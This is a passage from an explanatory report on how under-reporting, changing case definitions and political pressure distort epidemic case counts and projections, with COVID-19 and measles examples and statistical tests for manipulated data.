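# Forecasting epidemics from under-reported case counts: how reporting-error bands widen or distort projections

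## What a case count records and what a projection does with it

During an epidemic, health authorities publish case counts, usually daily or weekly. Epidemiologists fit models to these counts to estimate how fast the disease is spreading and project how many cases may follow. Early in an outbreak, most people who catch the disease are not counted, and the share who are counted changes as laboratories open, testing rules shift and the public becomes more alert. Analysts often put an error band around the early counts, meant to cover the missed cases, and project from the whole band instead of a single series of counts. Whether this improves the projection depends on the kind of error in the counts.

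In this report, an infection is a person who has caught the disease, whether or not anyone notices. A reported case is an infection that entered the official count under the case definition, the official rule in force at the time for who counts. The reporting rate, written ρ (rho), is the share of infections that become reported cases. Many epidemiologists call it ascertainment.

### From infection to reported case

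In Toronto in the spring of 2020, an infected person had to pass through six steps to appear in the city's count of laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 cases with symptoms. In *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of people who got through each step, using laboratory tallies, case records, published figures on test accuracy and an online survey of residents. Their average estimates imply 58 reported cases for every 1,000 infections.

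| Step | Share who pass it | Still in the chain, of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Develops symptoms | 83.4% | 834 |
| Meets the criteria for a test | 43.4% | 362 |
| Seeks care | 36.5% | 132 |
| Gets a test | 69.5% | 92 |
| Tests positive | 79.4% | 73 |
| Enters the public health record | 79.8% | 58 |

That makes ρ about 6%, or one reported case for every 17 infections. Desta and colleagues let each share vary within a range and got a mean of 18 infections per reported case, with 12 and 29 as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The least certain share is the one for getting a test. Only 17 to 23% of the survey respondents who had sought care said they were tested. The researchers thought this was too low to believe, so they used it as a minimum and took their most likely value, 75%, from a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Using 17% instead of 75% would give about 70 infections per reported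 case.

The count also depends on the case definition. Toronto's records held 9,014 cases in the general community for the period, but Desta and colleagues counted only the 5,530 with both symptoms and a positive laboratory test. An authority that changes its definition can shift its count by as much overnight, with no change in the disease.

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) separates people who never seek care from those who do but go unrecorded, because nobody orders the right test or sends in the form. The distinction is useful because different things affect each part. Press coverage sends more mildly ill people to a doctor, and doctors who are thinking about an outbreak order more tests. Both raise ρ during the weeks when an analyst is trying to read a trend. Moderate losses at each step also compound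 quickly. In a hypothetical example from the paper, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor and 55% of those reach the statistics, so there are 3.4 infections for each recorded case.

Counts can also err upward, when a patient visits several clinics and each files a report. *Understanding theoretically the impact of reporting of disease cases in epidemiology* (Rao, 2012) gives an example with 21 reports for 25 real cases. The 21 reports concern only 8 people, but dividing reports by cases gives a reporting rate of 84%.

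For COVID-19, *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) gives a delay of about five days from exposure to symptoms and another five to the report, so a case count describes infections from about ten days earlier. Where authorities record cases by the date of symptoms or of the test, the most recent counts are also incomplete because late reports are still arriving. An analyst who treats them as complete may see a decline that does not exist.

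### The growth-rate identity

Write I for the infections in a week and C for the reported cases that come of them. Then

C = ρI.

The growth rate of a count, written r, is the change per week in its natural logarithm. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, ln C = ln ρ + ln I, and subtracting one week from the next gives

ln(C₂/C₁) = ln(I₂/I₁) + ln(ρ₂/ρ₁).

In words, the growth rate of reported cases equals the growth rate of infections plus the growth rate of ρ. Suppose infections rise by a fifth in a week in which new testing sites open:

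| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Growth rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, I | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.18 |
| Reporting rate, ρ | 10% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Reported cases, C | 100 | 180 | 0.59 |

At these rates, reported cases double in about eight days, while infections take nearly four weeks to double. Even if infections had fallen to 800, the reported count would still have risen to 120.

If ρ is constant, it does not affect the growth rate of reported cases, whether it is 5% or 50%. Rao's warning that misreported counts give a misleading growth rate is too broad in this respect, since it applies only to misreporting that changes. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (2007) derives a similar result for reporting delays: a fixed delay does not affect the growth rate as long as growth is steadily exponential. Infections s weeks ago were then e^(−rs) times today's, so averaging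 over any fixed spread of delays multiplies today's infections by a constant, which can be included in ρ. If delays lengthen or shorten, the constant changes and affects the trend as a change in ρ would.

When ρ changes, the identity has one known quantity and two unknown ones. Spannaus, Papamarkou and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring the spread of COVID-19*, faced this problem in Tennessee, where reported cases dipped in April 2020. The dip appeared as a fall in transmission when they fitted a model with ρ fixed, and as a fall in reporting when they let ρ vary. Both models reproduced the data, and the researchers concede that no evidence favours either explanation. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore take a changing ρ from other data, such as antibody surveys.

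The number of tests, which authorities often publish, is only a rough proxy for ρ. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* subtracts the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of cases, which is right only if cases rise in proportion to tests. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* reports that cases rose by less than that from week to week, so subtracting the full growth in tests would usually take off too much. Some extra tests go to people with other illnesses and don't change ρ.

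### Three kinds of reporting error

Reporting error is the gap between the reported count and the number of infections. It can be a constant shortfall, a changing shortfall or random scatter. An error band that suits one of these can be wrong for another.

If a constant share of cases goes unreported, the count is too low by a fixed factor, but its trend is unchanged. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) checked this in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* by simulating an epidemic in a population of one million. They used only the reported cases to estimate the basic reproduction number, which is the number of people one infectious person infects when everyone is still susceptible. The estimate was unbiased when the reported share stayed at 10%.

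When the shortfall changes, it distorts the level by a different factor each week and biases the trend, upward while ρ rises and downward while it falls. In the same simulations, a steadily rising share gave estimates that were too high, and a falling share gave estimates that were too low. An abrupt change in testing criteria temporarily put estimates of current transmission off by as much as a factor of two. In real outbreaks, ρ tends to rise at the start. *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers* (2020) reports that growing test numbers led to consistent overestimates of growth at the start of COVID-19 waves. When mpox reached England in May 2022, cases grew at about 0.3 a day, doubling every two to three days, and *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) attributes part of that growth to a burst of reports as awareness spread.

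Even the direction of the drift can be uncertain. Desta and colleagues estimated 28, 20 and then 14 infections per reported case under three successive sets of testing rules in Toronto. That would mean ρ doubled, which would double the count even if infections stayed constant. But when they compared antibody survey results with reported cases, the ratio rose from about 5 infections per case in March and April to about 23 in May, with very wide margins of error. They suspect that antibodies were slow to appear in the early samples.

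Random scatter pushes single counts up or down by chance, which makes the level and trend less certain but leaves both right on average. If each of 1,000 infections independently has a 10% chance of being recorded, the count averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5. With 100 infections, it averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so early counts are much noisier relative to their size. Analysts who ignore this scatter understate the uncertainty in their estimates. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* demonstrates this with simulated outbreaks. In some of them, the true value fell outside the stated range more often than it should have. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that uncertainty can be understated in this way even where ρ is constant and the central estimate is sound. Real counts often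 scatter more than independent chance events would (overdispersion), which is one reason the choice of a formal error model matters.

Widening the band is a reasonable way to account for scatter in case counts, but it does not correct the trend when a rising reporting rate, ρ, has biased its slope.

### Extending the trend

A projection is any calculation of future counts. In the simplest version, the analyst plots ln C against time, fits a straight line and extends it. If the line has slope r, the projected count h weeks ahead is the present count times e^(rh). Models that track susceptible, infected and recovered people project much the same growth early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and slower growth later. Because r is in the exponent, an error in it compounds. In the example above, 180 cases growing at 0.59 a week become about 1,890 after four weeks. If infections keep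 growing at 0.18 a week and ρ stays at 15%, the actual count will be about 370.

Reporting error is only one source of uncertainty. Chance in transmission is another, especially when few people are infected, because any one of them may infect nobody or twenty others. The two are hard to tell apart in past counts, and Goldwasser and colleagues say the data cannot separate noise in infections from noise in reporting. But they affect later weeks differently, because twenty extra infections this week cause more infections next week, while twenty extra reports of infections that had happened anyway do not.

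A projection also depends on parameters that are poorly known, such as the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Pitzer and colleagues estimated the basic reproduction number for the United States at 3.45, with a 95% range of 3.44 to 3.46. They state that this narrow range reflects uncertainty in the growth rate alone. Other researchers had estimated medians of 4.0 to 7.1 for Europe and the United States. Because the growth rates were similar, Pitzer and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about the interval between infections.

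People also change their behaviour during an epidemic. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, found that a fairly small behavioural response delayed the peak in their model by up to 50%. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 26 models of US case numbers, only three of which assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

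One way round the problem is to state an assumption about behaviour instead of predicting it. A scenario projection describes what would happen if given assumptions held, for instance that schools close on a certain date, whereas a forecast describes what its author expects to happen, with probabilities. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) point out in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that the assumed scenario usually doesn't come about, so nobody can check the projection directly against later data.

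### Forecasting cases or forecasting infections

A forecaster has to say whether a forecast refers to C or to I. Most of the large COVID-19 forecasting efforts chose reported cases, including the ones that Lopez and colleagues and Bracher and colleagues evaluated. Reported cases are published within days, so anyone can score the forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know the level of ρ, but does need to judge how ρ will change, because reported cases depend partly on the reporting system. On 24 November 2020, for example, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record at once. Only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for this.

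Predicting how many people will fall ill requires estimating total infections, which in turn requires the level of ρ. An estimate of ρ that is half the true value doubles the estimated number of infections. No authority publishes the true number afterwards, so Bracher and colleagues do not treat estimates of total infections as genuine prediction tasks.

An analyst can easily mix the two targets by extending the error band on past counts upward to include unreported infections, then comparing the resulting projection of infections (I) with next month's reported cases (C).

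### Judging an interval

Suppose that every Monday a forecaster gives a prediction interval, a range such as 150 to 220 for the coming week's reported cases, and states a 95% chance that it will contain the reported number. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, so 19 weeks out of 20 would be 95% and 13 out of 20 would be 65%. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. A forecaster is overconfident if coverage is below the stated probability and underconfident if it is above. Twenty weeks provide limited evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have all 20 outcomes fall inside the intervals about a third of the time. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, computes coverage across many locations on the same date instead of across weeks.

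*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports shortfalls of this size. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the case numbers contained 62 to 69%, depending on the method.

Coverage alone is easy to obtain with wide intervals. A range from zero to the whole population always contains the true count but is uninformative. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow their intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should be as sharp as they can while remaining calibrated. They compare a weather forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere with one who knows only the long-run climate. Both achieve 95% coverage with their 95% intervals, but the first forecaster's intervals are 3.9 wide and the second's 5.5, in the units of the example. Similarly, one of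 the simple reference models in the study by Bracher and colleagues had coverage that compared well with that of most competitors, but its intervals were wide and its overall score was mediocre.

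## Finding out how early counts are wrong: testing, symptoms and political pressure

An analyst cannot tell from case counts alone how much of their growth comes from a rising reporting rate, but can usually find the dates when the reporting system changed. The first step is to list each change that affected who could be counted, with its date and whether it raised or lowered the count. Most entries come from testing guidelines, case definitions and laboratory bulletins.

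The list below covers mainland China in early 2020. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collects the seven case definitions that China's National Health Commission issued in seven weeks. The entries on testing and delays come from *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020). *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* gives the date when Hubei, the province around Wuhan, began applying the fifth definition.

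| Date in 2020 | Change | Push on the count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | First definition: a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a full genome sequence of the virus | Starts very low |
| 18 January | Second definition: failed antibiotic treatment no longer necessary; a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, now suffices | Up |
| 22 January | Third definition: new severity classes only | None |
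| From 23 January | Wuhan closes; people grow more alert and rapid tests more available | Up |
| From 24 January | Delay from becoming infectious to confirmation falls from about nine days to six | Up for a while |
| 27 January | Fourth definition: links to other affected areas count, and two of three types of clinical sign are enough | Up |
| 4 February | Fifth definition: doctors in Hubei may diagnose from lung images, without a virus test | Up once in use |
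| 12 February | Hubei starts to use the fifth definition | Up, abruptly |
| 18 February | Sixth definition: no more diagnosis from images alone | Down |
| 3 March | Seventh definition: antibody tests also count as proof | Up |

The fifth definition needs two entries because Hubei began using it eight days after the Commission issued it. An analyst who knew only the official date would look for the jump in the wrong week.

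Until mid-February, nearly every change on the list raised the count. An analyst who gives each day's count an independent error bar assumes that errors on different days tend to cancel, but these errors accumulated in one direction.

### Too few tests

Limited access to testing held down early case counts in the United States. *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation* describes 544 people with complete test results from 17 January to 29 February 2020, of whom 36 were positive. During this period, doctors consulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about whom to test, and its criteria at first favoured people who had travelled to China or had contact with a known case. Test kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories in early February had a faulty component, which left most of those laboratories unable to test. At the end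 of the month, the government widened the criteria and let more laboratories use their own tests. Tsang and colleagues note that US testing capacity rose from fewer than 300 people a day in late February to more than 10,000 in early March, and that the case total then increased rapidly.

*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* estimates the change by comparing simulated infections with reported cases. It estimates that the US had detected 9 in every 1,000 infections by 8 March (90% interval 1 to 35) and 17 in every 1,000 by 14 March (2 to 55). Both levels are very uncertain, but they come from the same simulations, so the ratio between them is probably less uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that ρ nearly doubled in six days. That alone would add about 0.74 a week to the growth rate of reported cases, enough to double them in less than a week even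 if infections were not growing.

By 18 April, the United States had 721,245 confirmed cases. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates about 6.5 million infections by that date, with a range of 3 to 20 infections per confirmed case. The central estimate makes ρ about 11%. The study attributes 86% of the shortfall (64 to 99%) to incomplete testing and the rest to wrong test results. This supports the view that a shortage of tests caused most of the gap, although "incomplete testing" also covers infected people who felt well and would not have sought a test anyway.

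The reporting rate then rose over the year. Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Burden and characteristics of COVID-19 in the United States during 2020*, fitted a transmission model to county data and estimated that ρ rose from 11.3% in March (95% interval 8.3 to 15.9%) to 24.5% in December (18.6 to 32.3%). *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* reports a similar path, with a median of 13.2% across states from March to May (range 3.2% to 39.7%), a drop in July and August, and national values between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year. The upward trend is more certain than any of the percentages, which depend on the assumed infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. A higher assumed rate implies fewer infections for the same number of deaths, and so a higher ρ.

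For a forecaster, the speed of such a change matters more than its total size. A rise from 11.3% to 24.5% over nine months adds only about 0.02 to the weekly growth rate of reported cases, which forecasters can usually ignore in a four-week projection. The rise in early March was more than thirty times as fast. Over longer periods, even a slow rise makes peaks hard to compare, because a winter peak with twice as many reported cases as the spring peak might represent the same number of infections.

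### Infections that nobody recognised

More tests would not have found every infection, since many infected people never seek care. Li and colleagues estimated how many infections went unreported in China before 23 January 2020, when the authorities stopped travel in and out of Wuhan.

Their model simulated the epidemic in 375 Chinese cities and divided infected people into those the authorities confirmed and those they did not. Unconfirmed people could be less contagious. Travel rates between cities came from phone-location data for the 2018 Lunar New Year season, scaled up to match official travel totals. A statistical filter then adjusted six unknown quantities, including the reporting rate and the relative contagiousness of unreported infections, until the simulated cases resembled the 801 that the authorities had recorded for 10 to 23 January.

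The geographic spread of reported cases can reveal unreported ones. By 23 January, ten cities had each recorded more than ten cases. When the researchers made unreported infections non-contagious in the model and changed nothing else, only one city passed ten, and recorded cases nationwide fell by 79%. The confirmed patients were too few to have spread the virus so widely, so people with unreported infections must have spread it too.

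Li and colleagues estimated that 14% of infections were reported (95% interval 10 to 18%) and that each unreported infection was 55% as contagious as a reported one (46 to 62%). Their method recovered the known values from simulated outbreaks, and infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan agreed with the estimate. The model groups together everyone the authorities missed, so the unreported 86% includes both mild cases and patients with pneumonia who did not meet the case definition because they had no link to Wuhan.

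The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* uses a different model and estimates ρ at 3.5% before 19 January, with an interval of 1.7 to 8.3% that doesn't overlap with the first one. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if its model is right, and at least one of these models must be wrong in some respect.

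In both models, reporting improved very quickly. Li and colleagues estimated a reporting rate of 65% for the period from 24 January to 3 February, and the other model has 36.6% after 19 January. Li and colleagues advise caution with their later figures because care-seeking and control measures kept changing. In the same fits, the number of people each infected person went on to infect fell from 2.38 to 1.34. Better reporting would therefore have caused a surge in reported cases just as the restrictions were starting to work.

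### One epidemic under seven definitions

Tsang and colleagues asked how the Chinese epidemic would have looked if one case definition had applied throughout. They used cases by date of symptom onset and assumed exponential growth until the lockdown of 23 January, with a different growth rate afterwards. They allowed each new definition to multiply the share of infections counted as cases. Because doctors reclassified patients who were already ill, they let each change also affect cases with onset up to ten days earlier.

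They estimated that the second definition multiplied the share by 7.1 (95% interval 4.8 to 10.9), the fourth by 2.8 (1.9 to 4.2) and the fifth by 4.2 (2.6 to 7.3). Together, these changes multiplied it by more than 80 in less than three weeks. If the fifth definition had applied from the start and laboratories had had enough testing capacity, China would have recorded 232,000 cases by 20 February (161,000 to 359,000), compared with the official 55,508. Even the larger figure would leave out many infected people with mild or no symptoms, because they would not have met the fifth definition.

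The correction also changes the speed of the epidemic before the lockdown:

| Region | Growth per day, corrected | Growth per day, uncorrected | Doubling time, corrected | Doubling time, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.08 | 0.15 | 8.7 days | 4.5 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 0.10 | 0.18 | 7.0 days | 3.9 days |
| Rest of mainland China | 0.10 | 0.19 | 7.0 days | 3.6 days |

For Wuhan, four weeks of growth at the corrected rate of 0.08 a day multiplies cases by about 9, while the uncorrected rate of 0.15 multiplies them by about 67. The 95% interval was 0.06 to 0.10 for the corrected rate and 0.14 to 0.17 for the uncorrected one, so a forecaster who ignored the case definitions would have had a narrow interval around the wrong rate. The correction also lowers the estimated basic reproduction number from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.8 and 2.0.

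The factor of 80 depends on the model's assumptions that each new definition raised the share of infections detected and that the effect was the same in every region. The second assumption is hard to defend for the fifth definition, because its main change, diagnosis from lung images, applied only in Hubei. This makes the estimate of 50,000 cases outside Hubei, against about 13,000 official ones, look especially doubtful. The model also assumes steady growth until the lockdown, so the multiplier for a definition includes the effect of anything else that sped up reporting in the same days, such as new laboratories.

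By contrast, *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* compared the editions and concluded that only the fifth, as Hubei applied it on 12 February, had caused an abrupt change in the counts, and it corrected for that one alone. It used cases by date of report, where a steep rise can mask such a change, so its finding doesn't rule out large effects in January. The two models of unreported infection support a big increase in ρ that month, but cannot show whether the definitions caused it. The uncorrected growth rates were probably too high, by an amount that depends on assumptions nobody has been able to check.

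### Political pressure

A low count can mean that officials held back cases they knew about, that an official rule excluded some cases, or that there were too few tests to find every case. The published number may be the same in all three situations, but an analyst should expect later counts to change differently. A testing shortage eases gradually as laboratories open, while a rule can change overnight and concealed cases can all appear at once.

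In Wuhan, these causes are hard to separate. The city's health commission held its total at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January 2020, while Hubei's provincial congress was in session. On 27 January the mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation before he could disclose information. In the data Tsang and colleagues used, at least 114 people who were later confirmed as cases had fallen ill by 1 January, so the flat total did not reflect a pause in the epidemic. But the researchers could not establish which definition had produced the first 41 cases, and the national definition of 15 January required a genome sequence, which few patients could get. The mayor's remark is evidence that the need for political approval delayed information, but it doesn't show how many cases were missing for that reason. When the study came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned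 against using it to promote the idea of a cover-up. The warning is fair, because a multiplier for a change of definition can't show motive.

Turkey is a clearer example of a restrictive rule. On 30 September 2020 its health minister, Fahrettin Koca, acknowledged that since late July the daily figure had left out people who tested positive but had no symptoms. Laboratories had been detecting these infections all along. When the ministry resumed publishing all positive tests on 25 November, it reported about 28,000 people, fewer than 7,000 of whom had symptoms. An analyst who took the old figure for a count of positive tests would have underestimated them by a factor of about four, and would then have seen the count quadruple in a day.

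In early June 2020, Brazil's health ministry removed the cumulative totals of cases and deaths from its website and published only each day's new ones. A Supreme Court judge ordered the ministry to restore the totals, and it did within days. State governments had kept publishing their own figures, so news organisations could add up a national total without the ministry. The ministry had suppressed a publication more than the underlying data, and this did less lasting harm to forecasts than an unannounced change in who counts as a case.

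The most recent dispute is over how to count measles deaths in the United States, during the country's worst outbreak since 1991. States typically count a death within 30 days of a confirmed infection unless an unrelated cause explains it, while the CDC now waits until the National Center for Health Statistics finds measles recorded as the underlying cause on the death certificate (Public Health Communications Collaborative, 2026). The World Health Organization's rule is close to the one the states use (Spotlight PA, 2026). KFF's *How Is The Federal Government Counting Measles Deaths?* (2026) explains the CDC's change as a move from notifiable disease reporting to vital statistics. Death certificates are slower, and *Explainer-How does the US count measles deaths?* (Lapid, 2026) reports that confirmation can take weeks.

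On 25 August 2026 Pennsylvania announced two measles-associated deaths. The next day Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, suggested that staff of the state's governor might have fabricated them. On 30 August the CDC replaced the two deaths in its weekly table with an asterisk and stated that the available information did not establish what role measles had played. CIDRAP's *‘Died with, not from’ was a real COVID problem*, an opinion piece by the Stanford physician Dr. Scott, recounts these events and points out that no finding had shown Pennsylvania's classification to be wrong. The county coroner had disputed the case of a newborn with a ruptured spleen. HealthDay's *Coroner Confirms Measles Killed Pennsylvania Infant as Federal Count Still Lags* (2026) reports that in September he concluded that measles had killed one of the two infants. His finding contradicts the suggestion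 of fabrication for at least that death.

Who made the decision is also disputed. *Who is Accountable for Measles Deaths?* (Rasmussen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, removed the two deaths on Kennedy's orders. Schwartz has said that relying on death certificates was her own decision, according to ABC News' *State health officials should make the call on measles deaths* (2026). The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the Reuters report concerns the removal of two deaths and her statement concerns the later rule.

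Scott accepts that doctors sometimes recorded COVID-19 in patients who died of something else. Many hospitals tested every patient on arrival, so people admitted with a stroke or a broken hip could be counted if they happened to be infected. During the Omicron wave, one review of veterans' records found that only 59% of COVID-19 hospital admissions among people with booster doses were due to the disease. Hospitals don't screen patients for measles, so a positive result nearly always means that a doctor had a reason to test, and a coincidental infection is much less likely. To judge whether the count for any disease is too high, an analyst needs to know who gets tested and why.

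Whatever the motive, the new rule delays the federal count and then makes deaths appear to rise too fast. In mid-September, KFF Health News' *CDC Lists No Measles Deaths For 2026* (2026) reported a federal count of zero, although Pennsylvania had confirmed two deaths. By mid-October the CDC had accepted two of the five deaths that states had reported, and by 7 December it had 12 against the states' 17. From October to December, the states' total rose 3.4-fold and the federal total sixfold. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the CDC catching up with the states' reports. The federal count may jump again, because the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which sets the definitions for such reports, has recommended that the CDC accept the states' count before the end of the year.

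### Looking for signs of manipulation

Outsiders can rarely inspect the original records, so they look for unusual patterns in the published numbers. One of the simplest is too little variation. If each person in a large population has a small, independent chance of dying of a disease on a given day, the number of deaths that day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more than this, because infections cluster and offices report less at weekends. A variance well below the mean is therefore suspicious.

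Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, examines how little Russia's reported daily COVID-19 deaths varied. In the first week of September 2021, the country reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths a day. The mean is 794.7 and the variance 10.6, whereas a Poisson process with that mean would have a variance of about 795. Kobak simulated a million weeks from a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and only seven varied so little. For the United States in the same week, the mean was 1,657 and the variance more than 130,000.

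Ordinary under-reporting does not produce this pattern. Suppose infections have mean m and variance v, and each has the same independent chance ρ of entering the count. The reported cases then have mean ρm and variance ρ²v + ρ(1 − ρ)m. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

variance / mean = 1 + ρ(v/m − 1).

If infections vary at least as much as a Poisson process, their variance-to-mean ratio, v/m, is at least 1. The ratio for reported cases is then also at least 1, however small the reporting probability ρ is. Missing 95% of infections at random moves the ratio closer to 1, but never below it.

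Kobak screened 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. To limit false alarms, he flagged a country only if it had at least 15 weeks with significantly low scatter, or four such weeks in a row. He puts the chance of honest Poisson counts meeting either condition at 0.0007. He flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. Screened separately, 82 of Russia's 85 regions were flagged, compared with none of 60 jurisdictions in the United States. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* applies a related test to daily case numbers.

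Low scatter does not prove fraud. A laboratory that can confirm only a fixed number of cases each day will produce a flat series, and officials may spread a backlog evenly over several days for convenience. Kobak considers limited laboratory capacity an unlikely explanation for most of the countries he flagged, because the pattern appeared mainly in deaths, which were far fewer than confirmed cases, and often in weeks when the numbers were below earlier peaks. He thinks the most likely cause is deliberate alteration, though not necessarily with malicious intent. The test also misses a lot of manipulation. An official can remove the same share of deaths throughout a very noisy series and still leave the variance well above the mean.

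First-digit tests are more popular but weaker. In many collections of numbers that span several powers of ten, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Campanelli (2023), in *Breaking Benford's law*, tested the weekly COVID-19 case counts of 100 countries and territories. Twenty-one deviated from the law with a p-value below 0.01, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

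The twenty-one governments that failed the Benford test did not necessarily invent numbers. Case counts follow the Benford pattern when they grow exponentially through several powers of ten, but not when an epidemic is under control. If a country keeps its weekly count between 200 and 399 for months, every count begins with 2 or 3, and the country fails the test even if its health service is honest and successful. A government could also hide 90% of its cases without affecting the result, because dividing every count by ten leaves the first digits unchanged, apart from rounding.

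A third check uses deaths from all causes, which are harder to hide than deaths from one disease. Statisticians estimate how many people would have died in a normal year and subtract that number from the actual total to get excess deaths. Kobak divides these by reported COVID-19 deaths. The ratio is around 1 or lower where reporting is reliable, but it was above 10 in Belarus, Egypt, Nicaragua and several other countries, between 3.5 and 10 in Russia, and about 3 in Turkey on incomplete data. A high ratio means that deaths are missing from the count, but scarce tests and honest misdiagnosis can cause this as well as deliberate undercounting. It is stronger evidence of deliberate undercounting when the reported numbers also have suspiciously low scatter, as they did in the eight countries with the highest ratios. The correlation between the two measures across 113 countries was only 0.41,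 so neither can replace the other.

Excess deaths are of limited help in the first weeks of an outbreak, because people die weeks after infection, registering the deaths takes more time, and many countries have no complete register. The scatter test needs only a week or two of daily counts, but the counts must be large enough. At three cases a day, a week with little scatter could be due to chance.

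### Smooth counts and narrow error bars

Many forecasting methods estimate reporting error from the scatter of the counts around a fitted curve. This estimate is badly wrong when the counts have been altered. The Russian deaths of early September 2021 have a standard deviation of 3.3, from which an analyst would calculate a 95% error bar of about 788 to 801 deaths a day. A Poisson process with the same mean would give a range of 739 to 850, more than eight times as wide, and real data vary at least that much. If the ratio of excess to reported deaths was at least 3.5 in that week, as it was over the pandemic as a whole, the actual number of deaths was about 2,800 a day or higher, far above both ranges.

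The more officials smooth the series, the more falsely precise the projection becomes. A straight line through the logarithms of those seven counts is nearly flat, and its slope appears so certain that a four-week projection would have a margin of only about 4% from this source. With Poisson scatter, the margin would run from roughly 30% below to 45% above.

Many dashboards openly smooth their data by publishing seven-day averages, which have much less scatter than daily counts. Each average shares six days of data with the previous day's, so an analyst who treats them as separate observations will also get error bars that are too small. The analyst should ask for the daily numbers.

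If the variance of daily counts is clearly below their mean, the series cannot be used to estimate its own error. The Poisson variance can serve as a minimum estimate, and data from comparable regions with credible reporting can give a more realistic one. Neither corrects a count that is several times too low. That correction requires an estimate of ρ from outside the case series.

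## Estimating the reporting rate week by week

An estimate of ρ has to come from data that depend less than case counts on who gets a test. Six kinds of evidence are in common use:

| Evidence | What it measures | When it arrives | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Past infections, if the analyst knows what share of them are fatal | About three to four weeks after infection, plus time to register the death | Wrong fatality ratio, missed deaths |
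| Antibody surveys | Share of people infected so far | Weeks to months after infection | Fading antibodies, too few positive results |
| Swabs from a random sample | Share of people carrying the virus now | Soon after each survey round | Wrong assumption about how long people test positive |
| Test positivity | Share of tests that are positive | With the case counts | Changes in who gets tested |
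| Wastewater | Amount of virus in sewage | Within days | Changes in how much virus each infected person sheds, rain |
| Known contacts | Share of new cases that tracers had already listed | After case investigation | Chains of infection that nobody has found |

An analyst can estimate the level of ρ from deaths and the two kinds of survey. The other sources mostly show whether ρ is changing. In the first weeks, the analyst may have none of these sources and have to rely on infected travellers detected abroad.

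### Deaths

People who die of a disease are more likely than people with mild cases to have been hospitalised and tested, so death counts are usually more complete than case counts. Russell, Golding and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections*, used this difference to estimate reporting rates in countries with more than ten COVID-19 deaths. If a disease kills 1.4% of people with symptoms but 7% of reported cases die, the authorities are probably recording one symptomatic person in five.

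The calculation has to allow for the delay between a report and a death. Suppose reported cases double every week, and 329 people have died by the end of week 4. Many patients who will die are still alive, especially among the newest cases. The third column below gives the share of eventual deaths that would normally have occurred by the end of week 4. These shares are invented; Russell and colleagues calculated theirs from the observed times between hospital admission and death.

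| Week of report | Reported cases | Share of eventual deaths that have occurred | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |
| Total | 15,000 | | 4,700 |

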